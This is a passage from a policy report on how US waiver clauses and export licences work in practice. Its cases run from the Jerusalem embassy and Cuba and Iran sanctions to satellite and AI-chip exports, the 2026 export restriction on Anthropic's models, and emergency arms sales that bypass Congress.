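The embassy opened on 14 May 2018, but President Trump signed two more waivers, in June and December, because the Act's definition of "United States Embassy" includes the ambassador's residence as well as the offices. The US set up an official residence in Jerusalem in March 2019, according to The Algemeiner's *US Secretary of State Confirms Full Implementation of Jerusalem Embassy Act* (2019). On 8 May, about a month before the last waiver was due to expire, Secretary of State Pompeo told Congress in *Determination Under the Jerusalem Embassy Act* (2019) that the Act's conditions had been met and no further waiver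 was necessary.

The waivers ended because a president chose to do what the Act required. Congress could have ended them earlier by removing the waiver clause. Members of the House introduced a bill to do so in 2011, but it never got out of committee.

### Title III of the Helms-Burton Act

Title III of the Cuban Liberty and Democratic Solidarity Act of 1996, usually called the Helms-Burton Act, lets Americans sue companies that "traffic" in property confiscated by the Cuban government, for example by using a port that once belonged to the claimant's family. The President can suspend the right to sue for six months at a time if the suspension is in the national interest and will speed Cuba's transition to democracy.

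Both conditions must be met, as with the child-soldier waivers since 2019. But the second condition is a forecast, and six months is too short to test it. If Cuba is no more democratic when the suspension expires, the President can say that the policy needs more time.

President Clinton allowed Title III to take effect in July 1996 but suspended the right to sue, so companies using confiscated property could become liable, but nobody could yet sue them. In a 1999 *Statement on Review of Title III* (The American Presidency Project), he said this had put businesses "on notice" and helped deter them from such deals. He also argued that the suspensions had let the US work with its allies, who had increased their pressure on Cuba. The European Union had renewed its common position on Cuba, and Poland and the Czech Republic had sponsored a United Nations resolution condemning Cuba's human rights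 abuses.

This account of how a suspended penalty can give a government bargaining power is plausible, but it comes from the president who was defending the policy. The same statement contains another possible explanation for the allies' firmness. Earlier that year, Cuba had passed a law against independent journalism and imprisoned four well-known dissidents after a closed trial.

Until 2019, every administration suspended the right to sue for six months at a time, as Sullivan (2019) explains in *Cuba*. That comes to roughly 45 periods over almost 23 years. Four presidents thus relied on the forecast that suspending the lawsuits would bring democracy closer, and they repeated it even though earlier forecasts had not come true.

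On 17 April 2019 Secretary of State Pompeo announced that Americans could sue from 2 May. He cited repression in Cuba and the Cuban government's support for President Maduro of Venezuela. The administration was also tightening other sanctions on Cuba, including limits on travel and on money sent to relatives.

Reversion had immediate effects in this case. By late June the descendants of two families had sued the cruise company Carnival over port facilities that Cuba confiscated in 1960, and Exxon Mobil had sued two Cuban state companies over a refinery and other assets. The European Union and Canada said they would not recognise any judgments and would allow counterclaims in their own courts.

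If an embassy waiver under the Jerusalem Act lapsed, the State Department would have to enforce the returning rule by restricting its own spending. Once the Title III suspension lapsed, private claimants could enforce the rule in court without any government action. This made the return of Title III more certain, and also harder for the government to control.

### Iran

Section 9411, the Iran clause, requires more at each renewal than the Jerusalem Act does. Under the U.S. Code, each new report must give the rationale and describe the sanctioned person's activity and what the US has done to get the responsible government to stop or punish it. The report must also assess how far the activity helped Iran to threaten the US or its allies, develop weapons, support terrorism or violate human rights.

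An official could still copy most of the previous report, but would at least have to give Congress the case against the waiver every six months. A Jerusalem report, by contrast, had to cover only the harm done by the funding limit.

Other Iran laws help explain why a president might rely on renewals for years. Congress made it much harder to end many of the sanctions than to waive them. According to the Congressional Research Service, a 2010 sanctions law lets the President waive several measures by finding that a waiver is in the national interest. To end most of that law permanently, the President must certify that Iran has stopped supporting terrorism and has verifiably dismantled its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its ballistic missiles. A president who wants to offer relief in exchange for anything less has to waive the sanctions temporarily and keep renewing the waivers.

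Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, the US promised to stop applying its nuclear-related sanctions once inspectors had verified Iran's first steps, but it had up to eight years to ask Congress for permanent changes. President Trump withdrew from the agreement in May 2018, and the State Department sent Congress revocations of the sanctions waivers without waiting for them to expire. It also issued a waiver to give companies time to wind down their business. The sanctions were fully back in force by 5 November.

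Under a 2011 law, foreign banks risked American sanctions for dealing with Iran's central bank unless their country was significantly reducing its purchases of Iranian oil. This is legally an exception, but it works like a waiver because it requires a decision about each country. Its condition is easier to check than a forecast about Cuban democracy because outsiders can estimate how much oil a country imports.

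In November 2018 the Trump administration granted this exception to eight buyers, including China, India, Japan and Turkey, for six months. The following April it announced that it would grant no more, and none had followed by July 2026. Letting the exceptions expire restored the threat of sanctions, but Iran continued to export oil, most of it to China.

The most recent relief was even shorter. In June 2026, after a war that began in late February and a ceasefire in April, the US and Iran signed a memorandum in which the US promised waivers for Iranian oil exports. The Treasury issued a general licence, which anyone who meets its terms can use, for oil sales from 22 June to 21 August. It revoked the licence on 7 July, after Iran had resumed firing on ships in the Strait of Hormuz. By mid-August the deadline for a final agreement had passed, the US was imposing new sanctions, and President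 Trump had declared the memorandum "over".

Renewal can also become routine when it keeps restrictions in place. Many of the sanctions on Iran rest on a national emergency that President Clinton declared in March 1995. Presidents have to renew it every year and have always done so, most recently in March 2026. Missing the deadline would have weakened the sanctions, whereas letting the embassy waiver lapse would have restored a penalty. Presidents kept renewing both, mostly because they wanted the existing policy to continue.

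### What the deadlines achieved

Three of these arrangements ended within three weeks in 2019. The administration announced the end of the Title III suspensions on 17 April and the end of the oil exceptions on 22 April, and it reported on 8 May that the embassy waivers were no longer needed. The Title III suspensions had lasted almost 23 years, the embassy waivers almost 20 and the latest oil exceptions about six months. The three probably ended so close together because one administration wanted a harder line on Cuba and Iran and an embassy in Jerusalem, rather than because of the deadlines.

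The deadlines did make some of these changes easier. The administration could end the oil exceptions by no longer granting them, but it had to formally revoke the nuclear-deal waivers to end them early. An expiry date also gives a waiver's critics a set time to press their case. The embassy waiver's approaching deadline prompted Anderson and Schwartz to report, in late November 2017, conflicting predictions about whether President Trump would renew it.

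The required reports achieved less. Each embassy waiver came with one, but the Jerusalem Act separately required the State Department to report every six months on progress towards opening the embassy, so Congress could have had regular information without a deadline on the waiver. The reports also did not lead Congress to change the clause during the 20 years that presidents used it.

A time limit gives a government bargaining power only if the other side believes the waiver might end, so a government that always renews gradually loses that power. A company deciding in 1997 whether to invest in confiscated Cuban property had reason to worry about the next six-month decision. After 20 years of suspensions, companies had much less reason to worry, although the lawsuits of 2019 show that ignoring the risk would have been a mistake.

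For an AI rule, renewal may also become harder to refuse over time. Suppose the director waives the evaluation of a model for 90 days and the evaluator is still not ready after a year. By then hospitals and software companies may depend on the model. Letting the waiver lapse would take the model away from them, a much bigger step than delaying its release would have been. The 2018 wind-down period for Iran dealt with a similar problem, since companies had made contracts while the sanctions were lifted.

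### An attempt to stop indefinite waivers

Congress has tried to limit long waivers by amending the International Religious Freedom Act of 1998. The Act provides for action against governments that violate religious freedom, and lets the President waive seven kinds of action. The original waiver clause, preserved in *22 USC 6447*, had no time limit. The President could waive an action if the government had stopped the violations, if the waiver would further the Act's purposes, or if an "important national interest" required it.

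In December 2016 Congress limited the first waiver to "a single, 180-day period", according to the current U.S. Code. To continue the waiver after that, the President must determine that the violations have stopped or that an important national interest requires it. The President can no longer justify the waiver just by arguing that it promotes religious freedom, for instance by keeping talks with the government going.

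The amendment is weaker than it first appears. A president can justify the first waiver by the national interest and, after 180 days, justify a second by the same test. The second waiver may last for "any additional specified period of time", and the clause sets no maximum, so a president could choose ten years. The Iran clause, by contrast, limits every renewal to 180 days.

Congress added that "ongoing and persistent waivers" do not fulfil the purposes of the Act, but it did so in a "sense of Congress" provision, which expresses an opinion and does not bind the President. The binding part requires an end date and a detailed justification, which the President may send as late as the day the waiver begins. An administration that wants to keep a waiver for years has to explain itself at least twice, but the amendment gives it no new reason to end it.

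## Waivers and licences in export control

In the 1990s an American company that wanted to launch its satellite on a Chinese rocket needed two permissions. The President had to waive a ban that Congress had passed after the Tiananmen Square crackdown, and a government department had to grant an export licence. Officials made the two decisions in different ways.

### How a licence differs from a waiver

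A licence, unlike a waiver, is the ordinary way to comply with a rule. Licensing officials decide whether to favour approval or denial based on a review policy rather than a legal standard. Rennack quotes two such policies from the rules on exports to China in 2016. Officials had "a general policy of approval" for goods with civilian uses, but a "presumption of denial" for goods that would contribute directly and significantly to China's military capabilities. A third option is to judge each case with no presumption. Officials with the same legal powers might therefore approve nearly all applications or almost none, depending on the policy.

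The review policy is usually set by regulation, which the agency can rewrite itself. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles most export licences, can do so immediately. The bureau noted in *Temporary General License* (2020), a rule about the Chinese company Huawei, that export rules of this kind need no public notice, comment period or delay before they take effect.

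| | Ban with a waiver | Licensing system |
|---|---|---|
| Normal result | Refusal | Depends on the review policy |
| Guide for the decision | Legal standard in a statute | Review policy, usually in a regulation |
| Who can change the guide | Congress | The agency |
| Ways to tighten | Refuse or end waivers | Refuse or revoke licences, change the review policy, require licences for more goods |

Approval rates are a poor measure of how strict a licensing system is, because companies tend to apply only when they expect to succeed. Suppose exporters have 100 possible sales. Under a policy of approval, they apply for 90 licences and get 81, a rate of 90%. Under a presumption of denial, they apply only for their ten strongest cases and get eight, a rate of 80%. The rates are similar even though sales are about 90% lower under the presumption of denial.

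### Satellites for China

President George H. W. Bush suspended export licences for satellites bound for Chinese rockets after the crackdown of June 1989, and Congress wrote the suspension into law. The law let him lift the ban by reporting that this was in the national interest. Almost at once, on 19 December 1989, he waived the ban for three satellites, as Rennack recounts. The same day he signed a law that barred the Export-Import Bank, a government lender, from financing trade with China, and waived that ban too.

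*China: Possible Missile Technology Transfers Under U.S. Satellite Export Policy* (Kan, 2003), a Congressional Research Service report, lists 13 waivers for 20 satellite projects. The totals by date are as follows.

| President | Waivers | Projects | Projects with China listed as the user | First and last waiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| George H. W. Bush | 3 | 9 | 1 | December 1989, September 1992 |
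| Clinton | 10 | 11 | 5 | July 1993, February 1998 |

Presidents Bush and Clinton issued waivers for similar numbers of projects, although Clinton signed more than three times as many waivers. The difference comes mostly from how they grouped projects into waivers. Bush covered six projects with one waiver in September 1992, whereas Clinton signed three separate waivers on a single day in February 1996.

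The more important change was that China would use more of the satellites itself. It was the listed user of one of Bush's nine projects and five of Clinton's eleven, and the table leaves out Hong Kong companies that Chinese state firms partly owned. A Chinese rocket company that launches a satellite for an Australian customer earns a fee and may learn something at the launch site. A satellite that China buys for itself can also carry its army's communications.

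Nobody has published a count of the waivers companies requested, so the invocation rate is unknown. Presidents sometimes refused requests. In April 1991 Bush granted a waiver for Australian and Swedish satellites but would not allow American parts for a Chinese one, the Dongfanghong-3, because China was selling missiles abroad. His spokesman said that a waiver "would not have been appropriate", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Bars U.S. Export to China of Satellite Gear*. The refusal lasted 16 months, until Bush approved the Dongfanghong-3 and five other projects together in September 1992.

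Satellites also came under separate sanctions for missile sales, and whether these blocked an export depended on which department issued the licence. When the Clinton administration imposed such sanctions in August 1993, the State Department argued that they blocked all satellite exports and the Commerce Department that they blocked none. The White House compromised that November, letting through two satellites that needed a Commerce licence but not five that needed a State licence. According to Kan, satellite makers had lobbied hard against the sanctions. In 1996 Clinton moved licensing of the remaining commercial communications satellites to the Commerce Department, reversing a decision by his Secretary of State.

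### The Loral waiver

In February 1996 a Chinese rocket exploded after lift-off and destroyed a satellite that the American company Loral had built. Chinese engineers traced the accident to the rocket's guidance system. The insurers wanted outside confirmation, so Loral led a committee of satellite companies that reviewed the Chinese findings. Loral later admitted that the committee had sent China a report before consulting the State Department.

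In May 1997 a classified Pentagon study reportedly concluded that the companies Loral and Hughes had made China's nuclear missiles more reliable and harmed American security. Loral denied giving China missile technology. The Justice Department opened a criminal investigation that September.

Loral was meanwhile trying to sell China a satellite, Chinasat-8. On 12 February 1998 the national security adviser, Samuel Berger, sent President Clinton a memorandum about the waiver the sale required. The State Department recommended the waiver, and the Defense Department and the arms control agency agreed. But the Justice Department's criminal division had warned that a waiver "could have a significant adverse impact on any prosecution" of Loral. A jury might well hesitate to convict a company of passing know-how to China if the President had since let it export something similar. Clinton signed the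 waiver on 18 February.

The New York Times reported the investigation in April 1998 and printed Berger's memorandum in May. Loral's chairman, Bernard Schwartz, was the largest individual donor to the Democratic Party in 1996, so the waiver looked to many like a favour. An internal Justice Department memo reportedly found no evidence that he had corruptly influenced the decision, but it recommended an independent prosecutor, which the Attorney General refused. Loral pointed out that its licence for Chinasat-8 prohibited technology transfer and required a separate licence for any future accident investigation.

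The investigation ended in January 2002 with a civil settlement and a $20 million fine. The waiver may have weakened the criminal case, or the case may never have been strong enough. Either way, the clause let the President weigh a satellite sale against a criminal investigation without telling Congress how he had done so, and Congress learned of the Justice Department's warning from a newspaper. The national-interest standard was broad enough to justify almost any decision.

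The satellite still did not go to China. Loral needed a further approval from the State Department, which reportedly returned the application in January 2001 without deciding it. Hughes had received a waiver for a mobile telephone satellite in June 1996, but the administration refused the export in February 1999 after the State and Defense Departments objected that the Chinese military would use the satellite. At least two of the 13 waivers therefore did not lead to the export they covered.

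The licensing departments were a stronger check than the waiver clause in these two cases, but both decisions came after the scandal had made approval risky. The trade publication Space News accused the State Department of holding up Chinasat-8 to punish Loral for an offence of which no court had found it guilty. Licensing does carry this danger, because an official can make a company wait for years without proving anything or even formally refusing.

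### What Congress changed in 1998

In May 1998 the House of Representatives voted 364 to 54 to ban satellite exports to China, but House and Senate negotiators dropped the ban. Senator Hutchinson proposed allowing waivers only in the "vital national security interest", with a detailed justification each time. Congress adopted the justification requirement but not the stricter standard, which it never openly rejected. According to Kan's 2002 edition, the defence authorisation act of October 1998 kept the national-interest standard and added requirements for waivers.

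The President must now send a justification covering 13 security and economic topics with each satellite waiver. At least 15 days before any export of missile equipment or technology to China, he must also certify that it will not harm the American launch industry or measurably improve China's missiles or rockets. Companies now need a licence to take part in an accident investigation, which closes the gap that let Loral's committee work without one. Congress also gave its opinion that presidents should not waive the ban for all satellites at once. A White House official had suggested doing so in March 1998, in return for Chinese cooperation on missile exports.

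The biggest change was probably the transfer of licensing from the Commerce Department back to the State Department, which Clinton "strongly opposed". Under the new arrangements, the Defense Department could veto an application, but the Commerce Department could only comment on it. The State Department said it would decide "solely on the basis of national security and foreign policy".

The transfer also gave Congress a role by making satellites subject to the Arms Export Control Act. The Act requires the State Department to notify Congress of large sales and, for China, to wait at least 30 days, during which Congress can pass a joint resolution against the sale. From fiscal year 2002, the department also had to give the appropriations committees 15 days' notice before spending money on processing a satellite licence for China.

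Clinton signed the first certification under the new requirement in May 1999, allowing the export of fuel and separation equipment that China needed to launch satellites for the Iridium telephone network. But as of October 2003, no satellite waiver had been granted since Loral's in February 1998.

It is hard to know how much credit the reforms deserve, because several other things happened at the same time. The State Department suspended the processing of satellite licences for China in February 2000 and agreed to resume it that November. It imposed new missile sanctions in September 2001 and again in September 2003, each time blocking satellite exports for two years. Demand had also collapsed, with commercial launches worldwide falling from 39 in 1999 to 16 in 2001. There were so few requests that nobody can tell how a president would have handled the 13-topic justification.

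Some companies avoided the waiver question by changing their launch plans. APT Satellite, a Hong Kong firm, had planned to launch a Loral satellite from China in 2003. Loral instead bought a half share in the satellite and arranged a launch with Sea Launch, a company in California. Kan suggests that Loral might have needed neither a licence nor a waiver, depending on who controlled the satellite. American satellite makers complained that the stricter controls were losing them business, and reported that their share of orders for large communications satellites fell from 76% in 1997 to 45% in 2000. But Congress's auditors found that the State and Commerce Departments took about the same time to process licences.

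Presidents continued to waive the Tiananmen sanctions for other goods. In October 2010 President Obama waived them for C-130 transport aircraft so that companies cleaning up oil spills in South-East Asia could refuel the planes in China (The Washington Times, 2010). The companies still needed an export licence. The director of Human Rights in China, a campaign group, objected that no spill was urgent and that the waiver came just after the imprisoned dissident Liu Xiaobo won the Nobel Peace Prize.

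By 2016, all but two of the Tiananmen sanctions had been waived or removed by presidents or made obsolete by events, according to Rennack. The two that remained were the suspension of a government investment-insurance programme and the limits on licences for arms and police equipment. The satellite ban itself was still law. Some of the other sanctions, including those on nuclear cooperation, were lifted entirely, as the Congressional Research Service noted in 2005. A weak legal standard had let presidents undo most of the statute over three decades without asking Congress to repeal it.

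### Huawei's temporary licence

On 16 May 2019 the US Bureau of Industry and Security added Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, and 68 of its affiliates outside the US to its Entity List. Exporters need a licence to send a listed organisation almost anything that American export rules cover. The Bureau reviewed licence applications for Huawei under a presumption of denial, meaning that it would refuse them by default.

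Small American telephone companies already ran their networks on Huawei equipment and could not maintain it without dealing with Huawei. Four days after the listing, the Bureau therefore issued a 90-day temporary general licence. According to the notice in the Federal Register, Huawei stayed on the list, but exporters no longer needed individual licences for dealings with it that involved maintaining existing networks, supporting existing phones or researching security flaws.

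The licence worked as an extension. Secretary of Commerce Wilbur Ross said it gave operators "time to make other arrangements" and gave his department time to work out long-term measures (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2019).

The operators needed much longer than 90 days. In August, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2019) extended the licence to 18 November, and *Temporary General License* (2019) then extended it to 16 February 2020. A rule of February 2020 extended it to 1 April, and a fourth extension ran to 15 May. The fifth and last extension ended on 13 August 2020, almost 15 months after the licence began.

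Users of the licence had to keep certifications and other records and show them to the Bureau on request. From August 2019 an exporter had to obtain the certification from the Huawei company it was dealing with, so the party vouching for the transaction was one the government distrusted and the one with the most to gain from it.

In March 2020 the Bureau asked the public whether the licence should continue. *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) describes the 25 replies. All 13 companies and trade associations wanted to keep the licence, while the 12 individuals, some anonymous, were highly critical of Huawei, the licence or the department. The companies' best argument was that millions of Huawei phones would be open to attack if Huawei could no longer work with American firms on software updates, which would defeat part of the purpose of the restrictions.

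The Bureau accepted this argument but rejected the case for keeping the whole licence. In May 2020 it told companies to work out what they would lose without it and to prepare individual applications. In August it let the temporary licence expire, replaced it with a narrower permanent authorisation for security work, and added 38 more Huawei affiliates to the list.

This ending looks quite different from the embassy waiver's 39 consecutive renewals. One reason is that the executive had restricted Huawei on its own initiative, so it wanted the restriction to take effect eventually. Another is that the licence gave operators time to complete a specific task, finding another supplier, and each extension left them less excuse for not having done so. The Bureau also separated the one activity that needed permanent permission from those that needed only time, so it did not have to keep renewing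 the whole licence for the sake of security updates.

The Entity List has another safeguard that waiver clauses usually lack. A committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments, joined at times by the Treasury, can add an organisation by majority vote but needs unanimity to remove one or change its entry, so a single department can block relief. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Restrictions on Huawei Technologies* describes bills that would also have required the Commerce Department to certify that certain conditions held before removing Huawei from the list, and to report on licence applications and approvals. One bill with such a certification requirement passed the Senate in June 2021.

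### Advanced AI chips

Chips for training and running AI models have been the most contested goods in American export control since 2022, when the government began to restrict their sale to China. Nvidia, the largest maker, responded by designing weaker chips for the Chinese market that needed no licence, including the H20. In April 2025 the government began to require a licence for the H20 as well, and Nvidia warned investors of a loss of up to $5.5 billion. In July the government assured Nvidia that it would grant the licences. It made both decisions without any change in the statute. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from these chip sales to China.

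The revenue share was a strange condition for a security licence. A fallback obligation is supposed to reduce the harm from setting a rule aside, but a payment doesn't reduce the military risk, and it gives the government a financial reason to approve more sales. Critics also argued that the revenue share was illegal, since the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids fees for licence applications.

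In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell a much more powerful chip, the H200, to approved customers in China, with 25% going to the US government. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the presumption of denial for chips of this class with case-by-case review. To get a licence, an exporter must certify that its exports will not cause shortages for American customers and have an independent US laboratory test the chips. For each product, the exporter may send China no more than half as much computing power as it sells in the US. The government arranged to collect its 25% as a tariff when the chips enter the US from factories in Taiwan for testing.

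The volume limit restrains sales to China, and outsiders could check it if the Bureau published the figures. But the limit rises with American demand. If American customers double their orders, the permitted sales to China double too, even though those sales are no safer than before.

Some members of Congress responded by proposing to extend to chips the kind of congressional review that the Arms Export Control Act already provides for satellites. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026, would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress before licensing advanced chips for China. Congress would then have 30 days to block the sale by joint resolution. The executive would still make the licensing decision, but each large sale would be visible before it happened, unlike the H20 and H200 approvals.

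### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to order the suspension of all access by foreign nationals to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then the two most advanced models of the American AI company Anthropic. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the order also covered foreigners inside the US, including Anthropic employees. Export law has long treated giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even if nothing crosses a border.

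Anthropic said it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. American customers also lost access, although the order did not mention them. The government was concerned about cybersecurity, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after what Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) describes as a review of national security concerns. Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

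Export control let officials impose a new restriction on two named products that customers were already using. A waiver clause could not have produced the events of these 18 days, because it only lets officials relax a rule that legislators have already made, and the worst a company can suffer is to have that rule applied to it. The power to impose new restrictions is a considerable advantage for a regulator facing a sudden danger, since Congress could not have passed a law in that time. But it also means that a developer that has met every published requirement may still suddenly lose its market.

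The power can affect companies that never receive an order. OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. A June 2026 executive order had called for voluntary government access to leading models before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) nevertheless concluded that the US now had a licensing system in practice. If so, the system has no published review policy, so developers cannot tell whether they face a presumption of approval or of denial.

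## Congress, the courts and decisions that avoid a waiver

Once a president has granted a waiver, Congress can cancel it only by passing a law, which the same president can veto. Congress used to have an easier method. From the 1930s, it wrote "legislative vetoes" into many statutes, which let one or both houses cancel an executive decision by a resolution that did not go to the president.

The Supreme Court ended the legislative veto in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha, a student born in Kenya, had overstayed his visa and could be deported. The law let the Attorney General suspend a deportation that would cause extreme hardship, a power very like a waiver, but it also let either house of Congress cancel the suspension. An immigration judge suspended Chadha's deportation, and the House voted to cancel that decision. The Court held that the House was in effect making law, and that a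 law must pass both houses and go to the president. Justice White, who dissented, counted nearly 200 other provisions that the ruling would undo.

A president who has just granted a waiver will normally veto a bill to cancel it. Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each house, so the waiver survives if 34 of the 100 senators vote to uphold the veto.

The president's power to veto has made it harder for Congress to block arms sales. When Congress began reviewing large sales in 1974, the two houses could together block a sale without the president's agreement. After *Chadha*, Congress rewrote the clause to require a joint resolution, which a president can veto. In May 1986 the Senate voted 73 to 22, and the House 356 to 62, to block a sale of missiles to Saudi Arabia. Under the old rule, those votes would have ended the sale. But President Reagan vetoed the resolution, and the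 Senate's 66 to 34 vote to override him fell one vote short. This is the closest Congress has come to blocking a sale, according to the Forum on the Arms Trade's *Examples of U.S. "Emergency" Arms Sales*.

Congress has never blocked an arms sale by resolution, as the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026) notes, but its objections have changed some sales. Reagan dropped the shoulder-fired Stinger missiles from the 1986 package on the day of his veto. In 2016, after members of Congress objected to using American aid to finance F-16 fighters for Pakistan, the State Department told Pakistan to pay for the jets itself, and Pakistan let the offer lapse.

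### Emergency arms sales

The Arms Export Control Act usually sets a waiting period of 30 days from the notice to Congress. It applies to major equipment worth at least $14 million and other arms worth at least $50 million, and it also covers satellites for China. For NATO members and a few close allies, including Israel, the waiting period is 15 days and the thresholds are higher.

The President can skip the wait by stating that "an emergency exists" requiring an immediate sale in the interests of national security. The Act does not define an emergency. Congress has tightened the clause only once. After President Carter first used it in 1979, Congress began requiring a detailed justification. Presidents have since delegated the decision to the Secretary of State.

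The table lists the known uses by date.

| Date | President | Buyers | Main items | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 March 1979 | Carter | North Yemen | Fighter aircraft, tanks, troop carriers | No figure |
| 29 May 1984 | Reagan | Saudi Arabia | Stinger missiles | No figure |
| 26 August 1990 | George H. W. Bush | Saudi Arabia | 24 fighter aircraft, 150 tanks | No figure |
| 24 May 2019 | Trump | Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates, Jordan | 22 transfers, including guided bombs | $8.1 billion |
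| 24 April 2022 | Biden | Ukraine | Ammunition | $165 million |
| 8 December 2023 | Biden | Israel | Tank shells | $106.5 million |
| 29 December 2023 | Biden | Israel | Artillery shells | $147.5 million |
| April 2024 | Biden | Ukraine | Support for air-defence missiles | $138 million |
| 10 May 2024 | Biden | Ukraine | Three rocket launchers | $30 million |
| 28 February 2025 | Trump | Israel | Bombs, guidance kits, bulldozers | Nearly $3 billion |
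| 6 March 2026 | Trump | Israel | Bombs | About $152 million |
| 19 March 2026 | Trump | United Arab Emirates, Jordan, Kuwait | Radars, missiles, aircraft support | $16–23 billion |
| 1 May 2026 | Trump | Qatar, Kuwait, Israel, United Arab Emirates | Air defence, guided rockets | $8.6 billion |

The values are the government's estimates when it announced each sale, and buyers may spend less. The 2022 to 2024 values come from announcements by the Pentagon agency that runs government-to-government sales. The March 2026 values are the least certain. The Standing's *State Department declares wartime emergency to bypass Congress* (2026), part of an anonymous online log, gives $151.8 million for a bomb sale to Israel that appears to be the 6 March sale. It gives $23 billion for the 19 March sales, but also lists a Defense News headline giving more than $16 billion for the air-defence sales.

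The list may be missing an early case. A Congressional Research Service footnote also includes Israel and Kuwait among the buyers before 2019, but it gives no date for Kuwait. The Israeli case is probably President George W. Bush's 2006 transfer of guided munitions from an American stockpile in Israel, made under a different statute.

Presidents used the clause three times in its first 45 years and on ten dates in the seven years from May 2019. Even if there was one more early case, use clearly became more frequent. Some of the ten dates covered many transfers at once. Counting each transfer separately gives at least 40 since 2019, including 22 under the first declaration of that period.

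Wars explain part of the increase. Every use since 2022 was for a country at war or close to the fighting, and Truthout counted the sales of May 2026 as the third emergency use during the war with Iran. Nearly three years passed between the 2019 declaration and the next one, so the 2019 declaration did not start a rush. PBS News' *The Biden administration once again bypasses Congress on an emergency weapons sale* (2023) still described such declarations as rare. Eight of the 13 dates fall between December 2023 and May 2026.

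Presidents Trump and Biden have each used the clause on five dates since 2019, but for very different amounts. Biden's emergency sales came to about $590 million, while Trump's came to at least $35 billion, or about 98% of the total. One item in the May 2026 sales, $4.01 billion of Patriot air-defence services for Qatar listed in Prothom Alo's *US bypasses congressional review for military sales of $8.6b*, was worth nearly seven times all of Biden's emergency sales. Presidents can evidently use a clause meant for urgent shipments to approve some of the largest orders too, which Congress has most reason to review.

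### The 2019 declaration

Since 1976 the executive has told the foreign affairs committees about major sales informally before sending the official notice. If a member of Congress places a "hold" on a sale at this stage, the State Department generally does not proceed, although this practice is only a custom. A hold needs no majority and the president cannot veto it, so after *Chadha* a single senior senator could delay a sale that majorities in both houses could not stop.

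By late March 2019, members of Congress had used holds to stop 16 arms transfers to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, mainly because of the number of civilians killed in the two countries' air campaign in Yemen. In May, Secretary of State Pompeo declared an emergency, citing threats from Iran, and released 22 transfers. Fifteen of them were under a hold, six for more than a year.

Members of Congress asked the department's inspector general to investigate. The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Department of State's Role in Arms Transfers* (2020) found that Pompeo's declaration had followed the Act because the documents contained everything the Act required. The reviewers did not consider whether there had been an emergency, explaining that the Act leaves the word undefined and gives the Secretary considerable discretion.

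The State Department blacked out some of the most useful facts in the public version of its watchdog's report. CNN's *State Dept watchdog finds Saudi arms sale was legal* (2020) describes them from a full copy that CNN obtained. Officials first proposed an emergency declaration on 3 April, after Pompeo asked for ways to proceed with the sales. He signed it 50 days later, on 23 May. The declaration skipped a 30-day review period. If the department had ignored the holds and sent Congress the ordinary notice on 3 April, that period would have ended about three weeks before Pompeo declared the emergency.

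The buyers also moved slowly. When the inspector general's staff did their research in late 2019, only four of the 22 transfers were complete, and $20 million of the $3.9 billion in government-to-government sales had reached a signed and funded agreement.

The department replied that officials had decided as threats from Iran were increasing, and that the most critical commercial deliveries followed almost at once. It also argued that the declaration had shown allies and enemies American resolve, and was itself "perhaps the most major 'deliverable'". Showing resolve may be a good reason to sell weapons, but the Act requires an emergency that calls for an immediate sale. The dates fit better with a decision to get past the holds than with such an emergency.

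The investigation did find one substantive failing, which was that the department had not fully assessed the risk that the guided bombs would kill civilians, or taken all the steps it could to reduce that risk. The details are in a classified annex, parts of which the department withheld even from Congress. In May 2020, before the report was finished, President Trump removed the inspector general, Steve Linick, on Pompeo's recommendation. Linick told Congress that a senior aide to Pompeo had tried to bully him into dropping the inquiry.

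On 20 June 2019 the Senate passed resolutions to block all 22 sales, and on 17 July the House passed three of the resolutions. President Trump vetoed those three on 24 July, and five days later the Senate failed to override him. By then the department had issued all 13 export licences for the commercial sales. Congress could still have stopped weapons that had not been delivered, but only by cancelling existing licences and contracts.

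A similar dispute began in 2026 over the sale of $2.8 billion of heavy bombs to Israel. Everett and Mueller (2026), in *Shaheen holds up $2.8B arms sale to Israel*, reported that the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee had held up the sale since July. The senior Democrat on the House committee announced a hold in September. Lee (2026), in *Top Democrat places hold on Trump administration's plan to sell heavy bombs*, thought the House hold was unlikely to matter, because the Secretary of State could declare an emergency, as he had for Israel the year before. According to Al-Monitor's *Rights, faith groups urge Congress to block $2.8B bomb sale to Israel* (2026), the State Department had given Congress only informal notice of the sale by the start of October. The holds coincided with a delay of more than two months.

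### What the courts will review

Opponents of a waiver can also sue, but many lack standing, which requires a plaintiff to show a concrete injury of their own. The people a waiver endangers may live abroad or be unable to prove that it will harm them in particular. Members of Congress rarely have standing either. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), the Supreme Court held that six members could not challenge a law they said reduced the power of their votes.

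If the case goes ahead, how much a court can review depends heavily on the wording of the clause. *Webster v. Doe* (1988) concerned a law that let the director of the CIA dismiss any employee when he "shall deem" it necessary or advisable in the interests of the United States. The Court held that this wording gave judges no standard to apply because it made dismissal depend on the director's opinion. It allowed the employee to pursue only his constitutional claims.

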